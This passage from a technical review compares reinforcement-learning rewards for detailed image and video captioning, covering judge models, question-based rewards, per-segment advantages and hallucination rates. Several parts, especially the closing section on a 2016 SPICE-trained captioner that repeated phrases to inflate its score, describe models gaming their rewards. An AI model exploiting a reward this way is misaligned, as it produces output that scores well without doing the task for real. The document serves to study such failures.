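| Base model and test images | Fine-tuned: precision / recall / F1 (%) | With reinforcement learning: precision / recall / F1 (%) |
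|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DOCCI | 78.2 / 62.4 / 68.6 | 77.6 / 66.1 / 70.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, DOCCI | 80.5 / 62.2 / 69.3 | 80.2 / 66.0 / 71.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, COCO | 77.2 / 71.6 / 73.7 | 76.4 / 75.7 / 75.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, COCO | 78.8 / 73.3 / 75.4 | 78.7 / 75.0 / 76.4 |

F1 improved in all four cases because recall rose, while precision fell slightly. The models learned to add missing objects more than to remove false ones. The word counts are consistent with this, since the trained model inserted more words and deleted fewer than the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning had already lowered precision, which was 83.6% for Qwen2-VL on DOCCI before any training. By this measure, the final captions contain a larger share of unsupported objects than the original model's, although they cover much more of the scene.

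The second draft accounts for only part of the gain. When Zhang and colleagues computed the reward from a single caption, Qwen2-VL reached an object F1 of 70.6% on DOCCI, about halfway between the fine-tuned model and the full method. The revision helped more with relations. A language model could correctly answer 28.4% of questions about relations from the caption with one draft and 30.5% with two.

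They also tried a reward based on CAPTURE, an existing score that combines objects, attributes and relations. The reward was the sum of both drafts' scores plus a bonus for improvement between them. With it, object F1 reached 70.4%. They suspect that a total score for a long caption changes too little after a single correct or incorrect edit.

F1 can also obscure the effect of penalizing mistakes. Removing the penalty lowered object precision, as described earlier, but F1 barely changed, from 71.6% to 71.5%.

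## Judge models, questions and image tests as checks on each claim

The saddle and the dog in caption C lower its precision equally because the reference lists neither. A model that looks at the photograph might be able to tell whether each is really there. Some rewards use a judge (a model that grades another model's output) to look for errors in the caption. Others use questions that a good caption should answer, or test whether the policy relies on the image at all. None of these rewards needs a reference graph, though several still need a reference caption.

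### Comparing two captions without the image

A judge model can check a caption without seeing the image or video. *Towards Comprehensive Video Captioning via Hierarchical Multi-Dimensional Verifiable Rewards* (2026) presents MVRCap, a video captioning system that uses a text-only language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as the judge. The judge compares the policy's caption with a reference caption, looking for invented objects, actions that contradict the reference and events in the wrong order, and returns a single score that is lower for more serious errors. Its instructions cover contradictions, not differences in wording, so a caption that says "rider" where the reference says "woman" should lose no points. The judge needs no separate parser or matcher, but it still can't tell a true addition, such as the saddle, from a false one, such as the dog, if the reference caption mentions neither.

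MVRCap adds a reward for coverage, based on questions that other models wrote in advance. There are about 205,000 questions for 5,000 videos, or 41 per video, in six groups: entities, actions, the order of events, camera work, setting and style. The judge answers them from the caption alone. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of groups and $Q_d$ the questions in group $d$, the reward is

$$R_{\text{cov}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\text{correct answers in group } d}{|Q_d|}.$$

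The formula averages within each group first, so a group with many questions doesn't dominate. The total reward adds the coverage and error scores and subtracts a penalty for overlong captions. With eight captions per video, the judge has to answer more than 300 questions at each step.

The fine-tuned model scored 50.5% on CAPability, a benchmark that reports the F1 of captions for content such as objects, colours and actions. Reinforcement learning with the full reward raised the score to 55.2%. Without the error check it was 53.2%, and without the coverage questions it was 52.9%, so the two parts seem to matter about equally. But F1 combines precision and recall, so these scores do not show whether the error check made false statements less common.

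### Showing the judge the image as well

The judge in *VCap* receives the image, a reference caption and the policy's caption, and grades them in a single pass. It first notes facts that the policy's caption omits or contradicts, and then checks each of them against the image. An omission counts only if the image shows the missing thing. A contradiction counts only if the image disagrees with the policy, so an error in the reference should do no harm. The judge returns a list of problems and three whole-number scores from 0 to 10, for correctness, completeness and text quality, which give the reward

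$$r = 0.05\, s_{\text{corr}} + 0.04\, s_{\text{comp}} + 0.01\, s_{\text{txt}}.$$

If caption A gets 7, 6 and 9, its reward is 0.68. Leaving out the dog might raise the correctness score to 10 and the reward to 0.83.

*VCap* uses a probability model to argue that even a poor reference can train a good captioner. Suppose the image contains $N$ facts, the reference mentions $m$ of them at random, and the caption gets $e$ facts wrong. The judge notices an error only if the reference mentions the fact in question. The probability that every error escapes is then

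$$P = \prod_{j=0}^{e-1} \frac{N-m-j}{N-j}.$$

If there are 20 facts and the reference contains 5 of them, the probability that three errors all go undetected is 15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18, or 0.40. If the reference contains 10, the probability is 0.11. Each further error makes this less likely whatever the size of the reference, so the best caption always has no errors. A similar formula for completeness favours captions that cover every fact. The paper concludes that a weak reference slows the policy's progress but does not limit how good it can become.

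This holds only if the reference is a random sample of the facts. Captions tend to mention the same prominent things, and the first references came from Qwen3-VL-8B, the same model that the team then trained. If that model never mentions saddles, no reference can expose an error about one. Reference captions also rarely say what is absent, so they are unlikely to contradict a claim about an invented dog. The judge's instructions tell it to look for objects that are not in the image, so it may still catch the dog, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

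The team trained on about 29,000 images and then retrained with parts of the reward removed. CapMAS and DecapBench are benchmarks for detailed captions. Factuality corresponds to precision, and coverage corresponds to recall.

| Training | CapMAS: factuality / coverage | DecapBench: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 76.3 / 71.3 | 82.7 / 55.6 |
| Full reward | 81.5 / 74.0 | 87.8 / 58.8 |
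| Judge without the reference caption | 76.3 / 70.2 | 85.8 / 53.2 |
| Judge without the image | 81.4 / 73.8 | 86.9 / 56.5 |
| No correctness score | 76.0 / 73.3 | 87.0 / 58.6 |
| No completeness score | 81.0 / 72.9 | 87.9 / 55.3 |

The image contributes surprisingly little. A judge that only compared the two captions achieved almost the whole gain in factuality, while one that only looked at the image achieved none of it. *VCap* explains that the reference points the judge to particular facts, and one wrong detail in a long caption may well be hard to find without such a hint. Comparing captions may also work well because a model probably repeats its true statements each time it describes an image, while its false ones vary. A second caption from the same model would then expose many of the false statements, but not those that recur.

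In a second round, the trained model wrote new references, and the team used them to train the original model again. Factuality rose to 86.4 and recall to 60.9, but precision on DecapBench fell to 86.4. The paper nevertheless describes the second round as better on every metric.

The paper also compares the reward with human judgement on 500 images. A larger judge model listed possible errors and omissions in captions from five models, and annotators confirmed or rejected them. The reward and the annotators agreed on which of two captions was better 61.1% of the time. Guessing would give 50% or somewhat more, because ties counted as agreement. The reward is therefore a weak signal, but training can still work if the reward's mistakes are not systematic.

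The trained model's captions averaged 1,511 words, compared with 351 to 497 for the other four models. Annotators confirmed 494 false statements in its captions, about one per image and a very low rate per word. They confirmed between 442 and 996 for each of the other models. However, the annotators did not see errors that the larger judge missed, and there could be many in captions this long.

### Separate rewards for correctness and completeness

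A single grade can hide which kind of error lowered it. *FGAIF* (2024) used separate reward models for object, attribute and relation errors. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, divide the reward differently, into one part for what the caption gets right about the image and another for how much of the image it covers. Let $\mathcal{Q}$ be a set of questions about the image and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of claims in the caption. The reward is

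$$R = \alpha\, \frac{\text{questions answered correctly from the caption}}{|\mathcal{Q}|} + (1-\alpha)\, \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} v(a),$$

where $v(a)$ is a judge's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how well the image supports claim $a$. For the first part the judge has only the caption, and for the second it has the image and one short claim.

The value of $\alpha$ is 0.05, so correctness has 19 times the weight of completeness. Tang and colleagues say they chose this weighting because hallucinations are rare. Presumably most captions in a group get similar correctness scores, so the small differences between them need a large weight to affect the advantages.

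The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-2B with each part alone and with both. The table shows results on two of their test sets, one of charts and one of images containing text. The first figure in each cell is the share of questions that a model could answer from the caption, and the second is a score for how many of the caption's claims the image supports.

| Reward | Charts: answered / supported (%) | Images with text: answered / supported (%) |
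|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 71.0 / 64.5 | 50.2 / 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 74.6 / 65.8 | 47.9 / 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 71.6 / 68.1 | 40.5 / 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 / 66.7 | 55.3 / 83.1 |

On images with text, the correctness reward alone lowered the share of answered questions by almost ten points, a milder form of what happened with Nguyen and colleagues' precision reward. The completeness reward alone also lowered this share, even though it rewards answering more questions. Differences of two or three points in this table may therefore be due to chance. Over nine test sets, the full reward raised the support score only from 70.2% to 70.6%.

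The judge may limit the gain. Tang and colleagues checked claims with Qwen3-VL-2B, the same model they were training. A model that mistakes a bush for a dog when it writes a caption could easily make the same mistake when it checks one. The reward also considers at most five claims per caption, which limits checking to about 50 short judgements for a group of five captions. If a caption makes 20 claims and one is false, a random choice of five would include the false one only a quarter of the time.

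### Questions for a reader that cannot see the image

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, use no judge of quality at all. They give the caption to a language model that cannot see the image, have it answer multiple-choice questions about the image, and use its accuracy as the reward:

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathcal{M}(c, q_k) = a_k\big],$$

where $c$ is the caption, $\mathcal{M}$ the language model, $q_k$ a question and $a_k$ its correct answer. For the photograph of the woman on horseback, a question might ask what she has on her head. Caption A provides the answer, but caption B leaves the language model to guess.

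Xing and colleagues used a large vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to write the questions. They then had a smaller one, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answer each question with and without the image, and kept only those it answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. This removes questions that can be answered from general knowledge. The policy was trained starting from the same 3B model, so the filter also removes questions about details too fine for that starting model to perceive. The remaining questions are therefore mostly about things the policy can already perceive but may not mention.

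Scoring takes little compute, since the language model has only 3 billion parameters and processes no images. The model is biased toward certain answer positions, so the program shuffles the options and draws several questions per caption, repeating some if necessary. In a smaller experiment, average accuracy was 47.3% with one draw per caption and 48.4% with four, and using more than four draws did not help. A few questions per image are also enough, since the trained model reached 48.0% with one question and 48.5% with three, compared with 40.6% before training.

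These figures come from Prism, an evaluation in which a language model answers benchmark questions from the caption alone. Across all the Prism benchmarks, training raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 39.9% to 48.3%, level with the 72-billion-parameter version without this training. The trained model's captions clearly convey much more about the image, but Prism works the same way as the reward, so it misses the same flaws.

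### What happens when a judge grades the whole caption

Xing and colleagues chose questions because they consider judges unreliable as rewards. To support this, they tested two judges that each graded the whole caption. The first was UnifiedReward, a 3-billion-parameter model trained to score images and text. During training, the captions became shorter until the policy wrote only ":description", and its Prism accuracy fell to 38.4%. The researchers attribute this to UnifiedReward's training data, which included many short captions that name only the main objects.

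The second judge, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, preferred long captions, so the policy learned to add long passages unrelated to the image. The policy's Prism accuracy still rose to 42.5%, but the questions improved it far more.

*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to video and reports a similar comparison. A Qwen3-VL judge raised average accuracy from 41.2% to 44.7%, and questions raised it to 47.5%. Questions did better in both comparisons, but they had an advantage because the evaluation also consisted of questions.

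The evidence against judges covers only small models that grade a whole caption at once, so the researchers' conclusion is broader than their evidence. The judges in VCap and CCCaption have more specific tasks, and neither pushed captions towards a single word. A judge's preference for length can still affect these methods, since VCap's captions are very long.

Question-based rewards also favour longer captions, because a longer caption is more likely to contain the answer to a given question and irrelevant material does not lower accuracy. When Yang, Xing and colleagues trained without a length term, captions grew until more than 30% exceeded the maximum length and were cut off. Their full reward therefore includes a term that equals 1 for captions up to 2,048 tokens and falls steadily to 0 at 3,072. With this term, caption length stabilised and benchmark results stayed about the same. For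 video, a further term checks that timestamps are validly formatted and in order, but not whether the events described happened at those times.

### False statements that no question covers

Suppose the questions about the photograph are what the woman is riding, what she has on her head and what stands behind her. The caption "A woman in a helmet rides a horse past a fence while a dog runs alongside" answers all three and gets the full reward, even though there is no dog in the photograph. Another question would not easily expose the error, because the model that writes the questions bases them on what is in the image. A question such as "Which animals are in the picture?" would work, but only if the options included both "a horse" and "a horse and a dog".

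False details about real objects are easier to catch. If the caption describes a brown horse as white and a question is about its colour, the language model gives the wrong answer. But the penalty is small, because if the caption didn't mention the colour, the language model would still have about a 25% chance of guessing correctly on a four-option question. The policy therefore earns more reward on average by naming a colour whenever that colour has more than a 25% chance of being right. If no question is about the colour, a wrong guess doesn't lower the reward. A precision reward would discourage most guesses of this kind.

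Accuracy on questions is thus closer to recall than to precision, and the results for CapRL++ on video are consistent with this. Dream-1K and CaReBench compare a caption's content with a reference description. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B before and after training.

| Test | Precision, before / after (%) | Recall, before / after (%) | F1, before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 89.4 / 82.3 | 33.4 / 45.4 | 48.6 / 58.5 |
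| CaReBench, actions | 81.5 / 70.5 | 23.9 / 40.6 | 36.9 / 51.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 80.3 / 70.6 | 29.9 / 54.8 | 43.6 / 61.7 |

F1 rises and precision falls everywhere. For objects in CaReBench, these averages imply that a typical caption contains about three times as many unsupported statements as before. Yang, Xing and colleagues accept that denser captions bring some hallucinations, but point out that many of the extra details are true and merely missing from the references. When they had Gemini-3-Flash write fuller references for Dream-1K and relaxed the matching for plausible details, precision still fell by seven points. Some of the decline is therefore probably real, but establishing how much would require checking the unmatched statements against the videos.

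The evidence for images is mixed. Tang and colleagues tracked correctness during training with a reward based on questions, and found that it dropped markedly in the later stages while the reward kept rising. Yet across nine datasets, they found that the finished CapRL model's support score was only slightly lower than that of the model it started from, at 66.9% against 67.8%. Yang, Xing and colleagues report that on another benchmark, HAT, factuality rose slightly, from 79.3% to 80.5%, while coverage rose from 59.3% to 73.7%. The share of false statements seems to have changed little by the end, but a caption that makes twice as many statements with the same share false contains twice as many false statements.

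Tang and colleagues had four models write questions and discarded those that added little variety, which left about ten per image for 44,000 images. On four Prism benchmarks, a policy trained with these questions scored 45.9%, compared with 44.1% for one trained with questions from a single model. More varied questions expose more omissions and more errors about real objects, but they miss invented objects, such as a dog that isn't in the image, so CCCaption also checks the caption's own claims.

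### Testing whether the policy uses the image

A model can also write a plausible caption from habit, as when it adds a fork to a plate of food. *VES-RFT* (2026) addresses this by rewarding the model for how much the image reduces its uncertainty. Suppose that after the words "a woman rides a", a model without the image considers "horse" and "bicycle" equally likely, and with the image it gives "horse" a probability of 99%. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, falls from 1 bit to 0.08 bits. If the model ignored the image, there would be no drop. But its uncertainty can fall just as much when it misreads the image, for example by mistaking a bush for a dog. *VES-RFT* also checks the objects that the model mentions, which can catch such mistakes if the check is accurate.

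*Scene Graph Thinking* (2026) rewards attention to the image region that a scene graph node describes. Attention is the set of weights that determine how strongly each part of the input influences the next word. High attention to the right region suggests that the model used it, but the model could attend to a horse and still call it a cow.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ViCrit*, avoid having to judge captions by planting the errors themselves. They start from detailed captions that people wrote, 196 words long on average, and have GPT-4 change one detail, such as an object, a colour, a number or a position. The policy receives the image and the altered caption and has to name the wrong words. If a caption of the photograph mentions a fence and GPT-4 changes it to a hedge, the correct answer is "hedge". The reward is

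$$r = 0.9\, r_{\text{answer}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{format}},$$

where $r_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 if the answer matches the planted words and 0 otherwise. The policy may copy neighbouring words along with the error. The program that checks the answer needs neither the image nor another model, so scoring costs almost nothing. GPT-4's work comes before training, when it prepares the 875,000 altered captions.

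This reward is exact about the planted error but does not account for other errors. Some of the original captions contain mistakes, which Wang and colleagues corrected for their benchmark but do not report correcting for training. A policy that points out one of these mistakes instead of the planted error gets no credit. A policy might also find some planted errors without using the image, if GPT-4's replacements sound slightly odd in context.

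The policy never writes a caption in this training, so any improvement in its captions has to carry over from learning to find errors. To test this, Wang and colleagues measured CHAIR on 500 COCO images. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 28.0% to 25.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and from 26.4% to 21.0% for the 72-billion-parameter version. They do not report how many real objects the captions mentioned, so the models may partly have become more cautious. Average accuracy on eight general benchmarks, including charts and mathematics, also rose by 2.4 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger, which caution in captioning can't explain.

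On a benchmark of 607 captions in which people had planted errors, the models became better at finding some types of error but not others.

| Type of error | 7 billion, before / after (%) | 72 billion, before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 23.8 / 46.3 | 36.3 / 48.8 |
| Number | 12.5 / 38.8 | 26.3 / 40.0 |
| Spatial position | 9.9 / 6.2 | 28.4 / 17.3 |
| Text in the image | 45.6 / 21.5 | 54.4 / 25.3 |
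| All eight types | 21.9 / 35.6 | 42.4 / 43.0 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the losses on position and text to an imbalance in the training data. If GPT-4 seldom altered these details, the policy earned more reward by checking others. For the larger model, the losses cancelled nearly all the gains on other types. Wang and colleagues argue that a model would have to perceive the whole scene to find every kind of planted error, but a policy can earn most of this reward by checking only the kinds of detail that GPT-4 usually changes.

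## How a score for the whole description changes individual words

The rider, helmet and horse in caption A are in the image, but the dog is not. GRPO turns the caption's score into one advantage and applies it to all 14 words, so it rewards or penalizes "dog" and "horse" equally. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of an output contributed to its reward.

### One advantage for true and false words

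Suppose captions A, B and C form a group, and each caption's reward is the F1 score of its objects. The advantages then depend on whether the matcher treats "rider" as a match for "woman".

| Caption | F1, "rider" accepted | Advantage | F1, identical labels only | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rider, helmet, horse, dog | 0.67 | +0.71 | 0.44 | −1.28 |
| B: woman, horse | 0.57 | −1.41 | 0.57 | +0.12 |
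| C: the list of ten objects | 0.67 | +0.71 | 0.67 | +1.16 |

If the matcher accepts "rider", the update makes every word of caption A more probable, including "dog", but if it requires identical labels, every word becomes less probable, including "horse" and "helmet". Either way, the words for the four invented objects in caption C become more probable.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. With "rider" accepted, B's F1 is only 0.10 below that of the other captions, but its advantage is 2.12 lower. *SD-GRPO* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also tests Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, which would give advantages of +0.03, −0.06 and +0.03 with the lenient matcher, and −0.12, +0.01 and +0.11 with the strict one. Small differences in score would then cause small updates, but each word's probability would still move in the same direction as it does with the division.

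A whole-caption score can still teach the policy about single words, because GRPO compares captions. Suppose eight captions of the photograph all name the horse, four also name the dog, and they are otherwise the same. The four with the dog score lower and get an advantage of −1, while the others get +1. Because "dog" appears only in captions with −1, the policy learns to leave it out. The updates for "horse" roughly cancel, since it appears equally often with −1 and +1.

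This works less well for long captions, where many details differ at once. If the reward is the average over $n$ claims whose correctness varies independently and equally, the correlation between a caption's advantage and the correctness of any one claim is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.5 for 4 claims and 0.22 for 20. The rest of the advantage is noise for that claim. Enough samples average out the noise, but not a systematic link between claims. If captions that mention the real fence also tend to add the dog, a recall reward will reinforce both.

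### Separate advantages for separate segments

Kim and colleagues' method, SD-GRPO, gives each segment of an output its own advantage. In their main experiment, they placed three, five or seven photographs side by side and had a model write a short description of each. A program scored every description separately by its similarity to a human-written one. Ordinary GRPO averages these scores into one advantage. SD-GRPO instead compares each description only with the group's other descriptions of the same photograph:

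$$A_{i,s} = \frac{r_{i,s} - \mathrm{mean}(r_{1,s}, \dots, r_{G,s})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{1,s}, \dots, r_{G,s})},$$

where $r_{i,s}$ is the score of segment $s$ in output $i$. A poor description of one photograph therefore no longer lowers the advantage of a good description of another.

Kim and colleagues also calculate how much error the single advantage introduces. If $\kappa_s$ is its correlation with the segment's own advantage, the average squared difference between the two is $2(1-\kappa_s)$. With seven independent segments of equal variance, $\kappa_s$ is $1/\sqrt{7}$ and the error is 1.24, which exceeds the variance of the segment's own advantage, 1. They argue that the error is also more harmful in longer segments because it affects more tokens. But the correct part of the update grows with length in the same way, so length alone does not worsen the ratio of error to signal.

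The table gives the similarity scores after training two sizes of Qwen3-VL, averaged over three runs.

| Photographs | 2 billion parameters: one advantage / one per segment | 4 billion parameters: one advantage / one per segment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.370 / 0.383 | 0.365 / 0.380 |
| 5 | 0.354 / 0.368 | 0.341 / 0.353 |
| 7 | 0.332 / 0.357 | 0.323 / 0.351 |

The gain is clearest with seven photographs, as the theory predicts. With three or five photographs, the larger model's gain is about the size of the variation between runs. In a second experiment, models answered four questions about a set of charts. Separate advantages raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points when the models reasoned before each answer, but the results were mixed when they answered directly. The test had only 272 questions, so one percentage point is about three questions.

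Segments of an ordinary caption are harder to separate, partly because they depend on one another. For scientific figures whose parts share a context, the best results came from averaging each segment's advantage with the whole output's advantage. A text-only GPT-4o judge preferred the resulting captions to those from ordinary GRPO by 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points. Free prose also lacks fixed segments. The third sentence may describe the fence in one caption and the dog in another, so comparing the two would partly measure which subject is easier to describe. Kim and colleagues suggest having a language model divide such text. Their experiments reward similarity to a reference text, so they do not show whether separate advantages reduce hallucination.

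Research on image generators supports the idea that scores for separate parts of an output should each be applied to the part they measure. *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* (2026) trains a model to draw legible text in pictures, with a reward for each region. Averaging these rewards into one score for the picture made most measures of Chinese text worse, because badly drawn regions lowered the score of good ones. Applying each reward to its own region gave the best results.

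Several captioning rewards make the score finer without distinguishing between the words of a caption. For video, *VCap* also has its judge grade the description of one randomly chosen segment, because a judge of the whole video misses local details. It adds this grade to the overall one, so each sample still gets a single number. Graded matching, as in Chen and colleagues' Soft Recall, distinguishes better between captions but still not between the words within one.

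### Rewards that depend on position

Errors are spread unevenly through a long caption. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied captions that six models wrote for 198 images. A language model split a detailed human caption of each image into claims. A second language model marked each claim as supported, contradicted or missing in the generated caption, and quoted the relevant words. The researchers then divided each generated caption into quarters. A sentence counts as supported if it supports at least one claim, contradicted if it only conflicts with claims, and generic if it bears on none. The table shows averages over the six models, with more weight for sentences about details and relations.

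| Part of the caption | Supported (%) | Contradicted (%) | Generic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 52.7 | 37.0 | 10.3 |
| Second quarter | 45.3 | 47.3 | 7.4 |
| Third quarter | 43.4 | 46.8 | 9.9 |
| Last quarter | 33.3 | 38.6 | 28.1 |

Contradictions peak in the middle of a caption, where models add finer details. Near the end, captions tend to become vague, with sentences such as "the overall atmosphere is calm and pleasant". In three of the six models, the last quarter contained fewer contradictions than the first. Captions by GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro also had more generic sentences toward the end.

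The contradiction rates are surprisingly high, implying several false statements per caption. *VCap*'s annotators confirmed only one or two per image, although they checked only errors that a judge had already listed. Volunteers compared 150 of the contradicted sentences with the images and agreed that 93% were wrong. The absolute rates are still uncertain, but the comparison between quarters is more reliable because the same judge checked every quarter.

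Hu and colleagues turned this diagnosis into a reward called PAGER, which has four terms. The main one covers the claims in the reference:

$$R_{\text{cov}} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_i w_i \big(\mathbb{1}[\text{claim } i \text{ supported}] - 0.5 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{claim } i \text{ contradicted}]\big),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of a claim and $W$ the total. Objects have a weight of 1, relations 1.5 and visual details 2. The other terms are:

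- a bonus of 0.3 times the weighted share of claims that are details or relations and find support in the middle half of the caption
- a penalty of 0.2 times the share of sentences in the last quarter that a judge considers generic
- a length penalty, $0.05 \log(1 + \text{excess})$, where the excess is the number of characters above 512 plus 100 per reference claim.

PAGER adds these terms into one number and trains with GRPO, so every word of a caption still gets the same advantage, even though the score depends on position.

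The formula also rewards some guesses. If the reference mentions the horse's colour, naming a colour raises the expected reward when the guess has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. In the middle of the caption, the bonus lowers this threshold to 28%. An invented object may go unpenalized. For example, replacing a vague last sentence with "A dog runs alongside" would raise the reward, because the new sentence contradicts no claim about the woman, the horse or the fence and is too concrete to count as generic.

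Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B with PAGER and compared it with the original model, a fine-tuned version, and CapRL, Xing and colleagues' question-based method. In the next table, every sentence counts equally. The middle excess is the average share of contradicted sentences in the second and third quarters minus the share in the first quarter.

| Model | Middle excess (points) | Last quarter: supported / contradicted / generic (%) |
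|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.6 | 29.0 / 29.8 / 41.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 9.1 | 29.6 / 26.7 / 43.7 |
| CapRL | 12.5 | 39.5 / 28.3 / 32.2 |
| PAGER | 3.6 | 43.6 / 23.5 / 32.9 |

Without the middle bonus, the middle excess was 10.3 points, so the bonus seems to work even though it makes guesses more attractive. The policy may partly have learned to use the middle for details it can support. Replacing the separate middle and end terms with a weight that rises towards the end made the last quarter less generic (30.7%) but more often wrong (29.1%).

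A judge model not used in training gave similar results for PAGER. The policy also shows little sign of having learned to end captions with invented objects. Volunteers checked about 100 generic sentences from the last quarter of each model's captions and found false details in 4% of them for the original model and 5% for the trained one.

These figures are shares, however, and PAGER's captions are much longer than the original model's, at 412 tokens against 257 on one test set and 423 against 229 on the other. If sentences stayed about the same length, the last quarter of a PAGER caption contains roughly 25% to 50% more contradicted sentences than before, even though their share fell. PAGER and CapRL score similarly on general measures of caption quality, with PAGER ahead by 0.642 to 0.640 on one and CapRL ahead by 0.552 to 0.526 on another. Five volunteers chose PAGER's caption as the best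 of three in 78% of cases, but they were acquaintances of the researchers.

### The disagreement over the KL penalty

The KL penalty differs from one word to the next even when the reward does not. Nguyen and colleagues subtract it at each token:

$$\hat{R}_t = R_t - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid S_t) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid S_t)\big),$$

where $S_t$ is the image and the text so far, and $R_t$ is zero until the caption is complete. They want the penalty to provide feedback throughout a long caption, as well as to prevent bare lists of objects.

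The divergence penalty should affect lists more than hallucinations. Suppose the original model gives "dog" and "fence" a probability of 50% each, and the policy lowers "dog" to 10%. The divergence is 0.37. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, its starting value in their training, this subtracts 0.04 from a reward that can reach 1. Now suppose the policy starts a list by writing a comma after "woman", where the original model gives a comma a probability of 1%. If the policy is nearly certain of the comma, the divergence is about 4.6 and the penalty is 0.46. The penalty is smaller for later commas, because the original model would also continue a list once it had begun.

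Chen and colleagues got better scene graphs without the penalty, mainly because fewer outputs were unusable. The two positions are compatible, because the penalty's usefulness depends on the behaviour it preserves. Nguyen's team started from a model that writes fluent prose. The 7-billion-parameter model behind R1-SGG produced unusable graphs for 54.5% of VG150's images without fine-tuning, and still often produced them with it. The penalty holds the policy close to the starting model, so it also preserves that model's formatting errors.

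How much of the output the reward checks also matters. R1-SGG's reward checks the format, labels, boxes and relations, which covers most of a scene graph's content. Nguyen's F1 reward checks only the objects in a caption, so the penalty has to protect much more of the text. But neither R1-SGG's reward nor Chen and colleagues' evaluation lowers the score for false relations, so the penalty might still have limited the surplus relations that Makarov and colleagues later found.

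Neither study settles the question for captions. Nguyen and colleagues report no run without the penalty, so the risk of lists has been argued but not measured. They also trained only a small set of vectors placed before the prompt, which may itself have kept the prose intact. Other researchers choose the penalty coefficient to suit the output. Kim and colleagues used 0 for short answers about charts, 0.01 for descriptions of photographs and 0.04 for captions of scientific figures, and Hu and colleagues used 0.01.

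### How reinforcement learning can increase hallucination

Training can also make a model hallucinate more when its reward does not check the description at all. In *Ground What You See*, Pan, Gan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason about images and videos before answering questions. Ordinary GRPO improved the model's answers in mathematics but made it do worse on two hallucination tests, VideoHallucer for videos and POPE for images.

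| Training | VideoHallucer | POPE | MathVista (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | 84.4 | 63.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43.5 | 82.2 | 54.7 |
| GRPO | 42.3 | 83.6 | 69.3 |
| GRPO with the remedy below | 50.8 | 88.7 | 69.4 |

Pan and colleagues identify three causes, one of which is misreading the image at the start. If the model first describes the image wrongly, its later reasoning builds on that description, and a reward for the final answer does not correct the description directly. They therefore have the model plan where to look and write a caption before it reasons. As in CapRL, the caption earns its own reward if a language model can answer the question from the caption without seeing the image.

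Another cause is too little variety in the answers the model tries. A positive advantage raises the probability of the words the model has just written, and a negative one spreads probability to other words. Training mostly on questions the model already answers correctly can therefore make it overconfident. The researchers sampled 64 answers per question and kept the half of the questions whose rewards varied most. This may also have helped by removing many groups with nearly equal scores, where GRPO enlarges accidental differences.

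The last cause is that training examples can conflict, because all images share the same network. An example's gradient is the direction in which it would move the network's parameters, and an update on one example changes the model's predictions on another roughly in proportion to the similarity of their gradients. Rewarding a caption that mentions a dog in one riding scene could make "dog" more likely in other riding scenes. Pan and colleagues add a training term that pushes pairs of examples apart if their gradients are too similar and pulls the others together, so that training on one example can still improve predictions on another.

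Each part of the remedy seems to contribute. The full version scored 50.8 on VideoHallucer. The score was 47.6 without the caption stage, 48.6 with the caption but without its reward, 49.4 with all questions instead of the selected half, and 48.3 without the term for conflicts. All four variants still did better than the untrained model.

The evidence that reinforcement learning itself causes the problem is weaker. Supervised fine-tuning also lowered scores on both hallucination benchmarks, and GRPO lowered POPE by only 0.8 points, less than supervised fine-tuning did, so the training data may be partly responsible. The experiment also tested rewards for answers, and a reward that checks the objects in a caption would penalise some of the errors that this training did not.

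## How trained models exploit grounding rewards

A policy exploited a graph-based reward as early as 2016, the year Anderson and colleagues published SPICE. In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) taught a model to imitate COCO's captions, then trained it further with SPICE as the only reward. For a photograph of a red fire truck, the model wrote "a red double decker bus on a city street on a street" and kept writing about buses and streets until it reached the 30-word limit.

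The weakness is in SPICE's parser, which merges nodes with the same name, so "a bus on the street" adds the same relation however often the caption repeats it. Repetition therefore doesn't lower precision, any further phrase might match the reference, and the score doesn't measure grammar. Anderson and colleagues left fluency out of SPICE to keep the metric simple, but suggested that users could add a measure of it, such as one based on the probability a language model assigns to the words.

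In two of the four examples that Liu and colleagues print, the captions also kept an error from before reinforcement learning. In one, the model still called the fire truck a bus. In the other, it still described a laptop in front of a man who is looking through a book, although none of the five human captions mentions a laptop.

Liu and colleagues explain the failure by arguing that a good metric should give high scores to captions that people like, and only to those captions. SPICE meets only the first condition. Its high correlation with human judgements was measured on captions from existing systems, so it did not show how SPICE would score captions from a system trained to maximize it.

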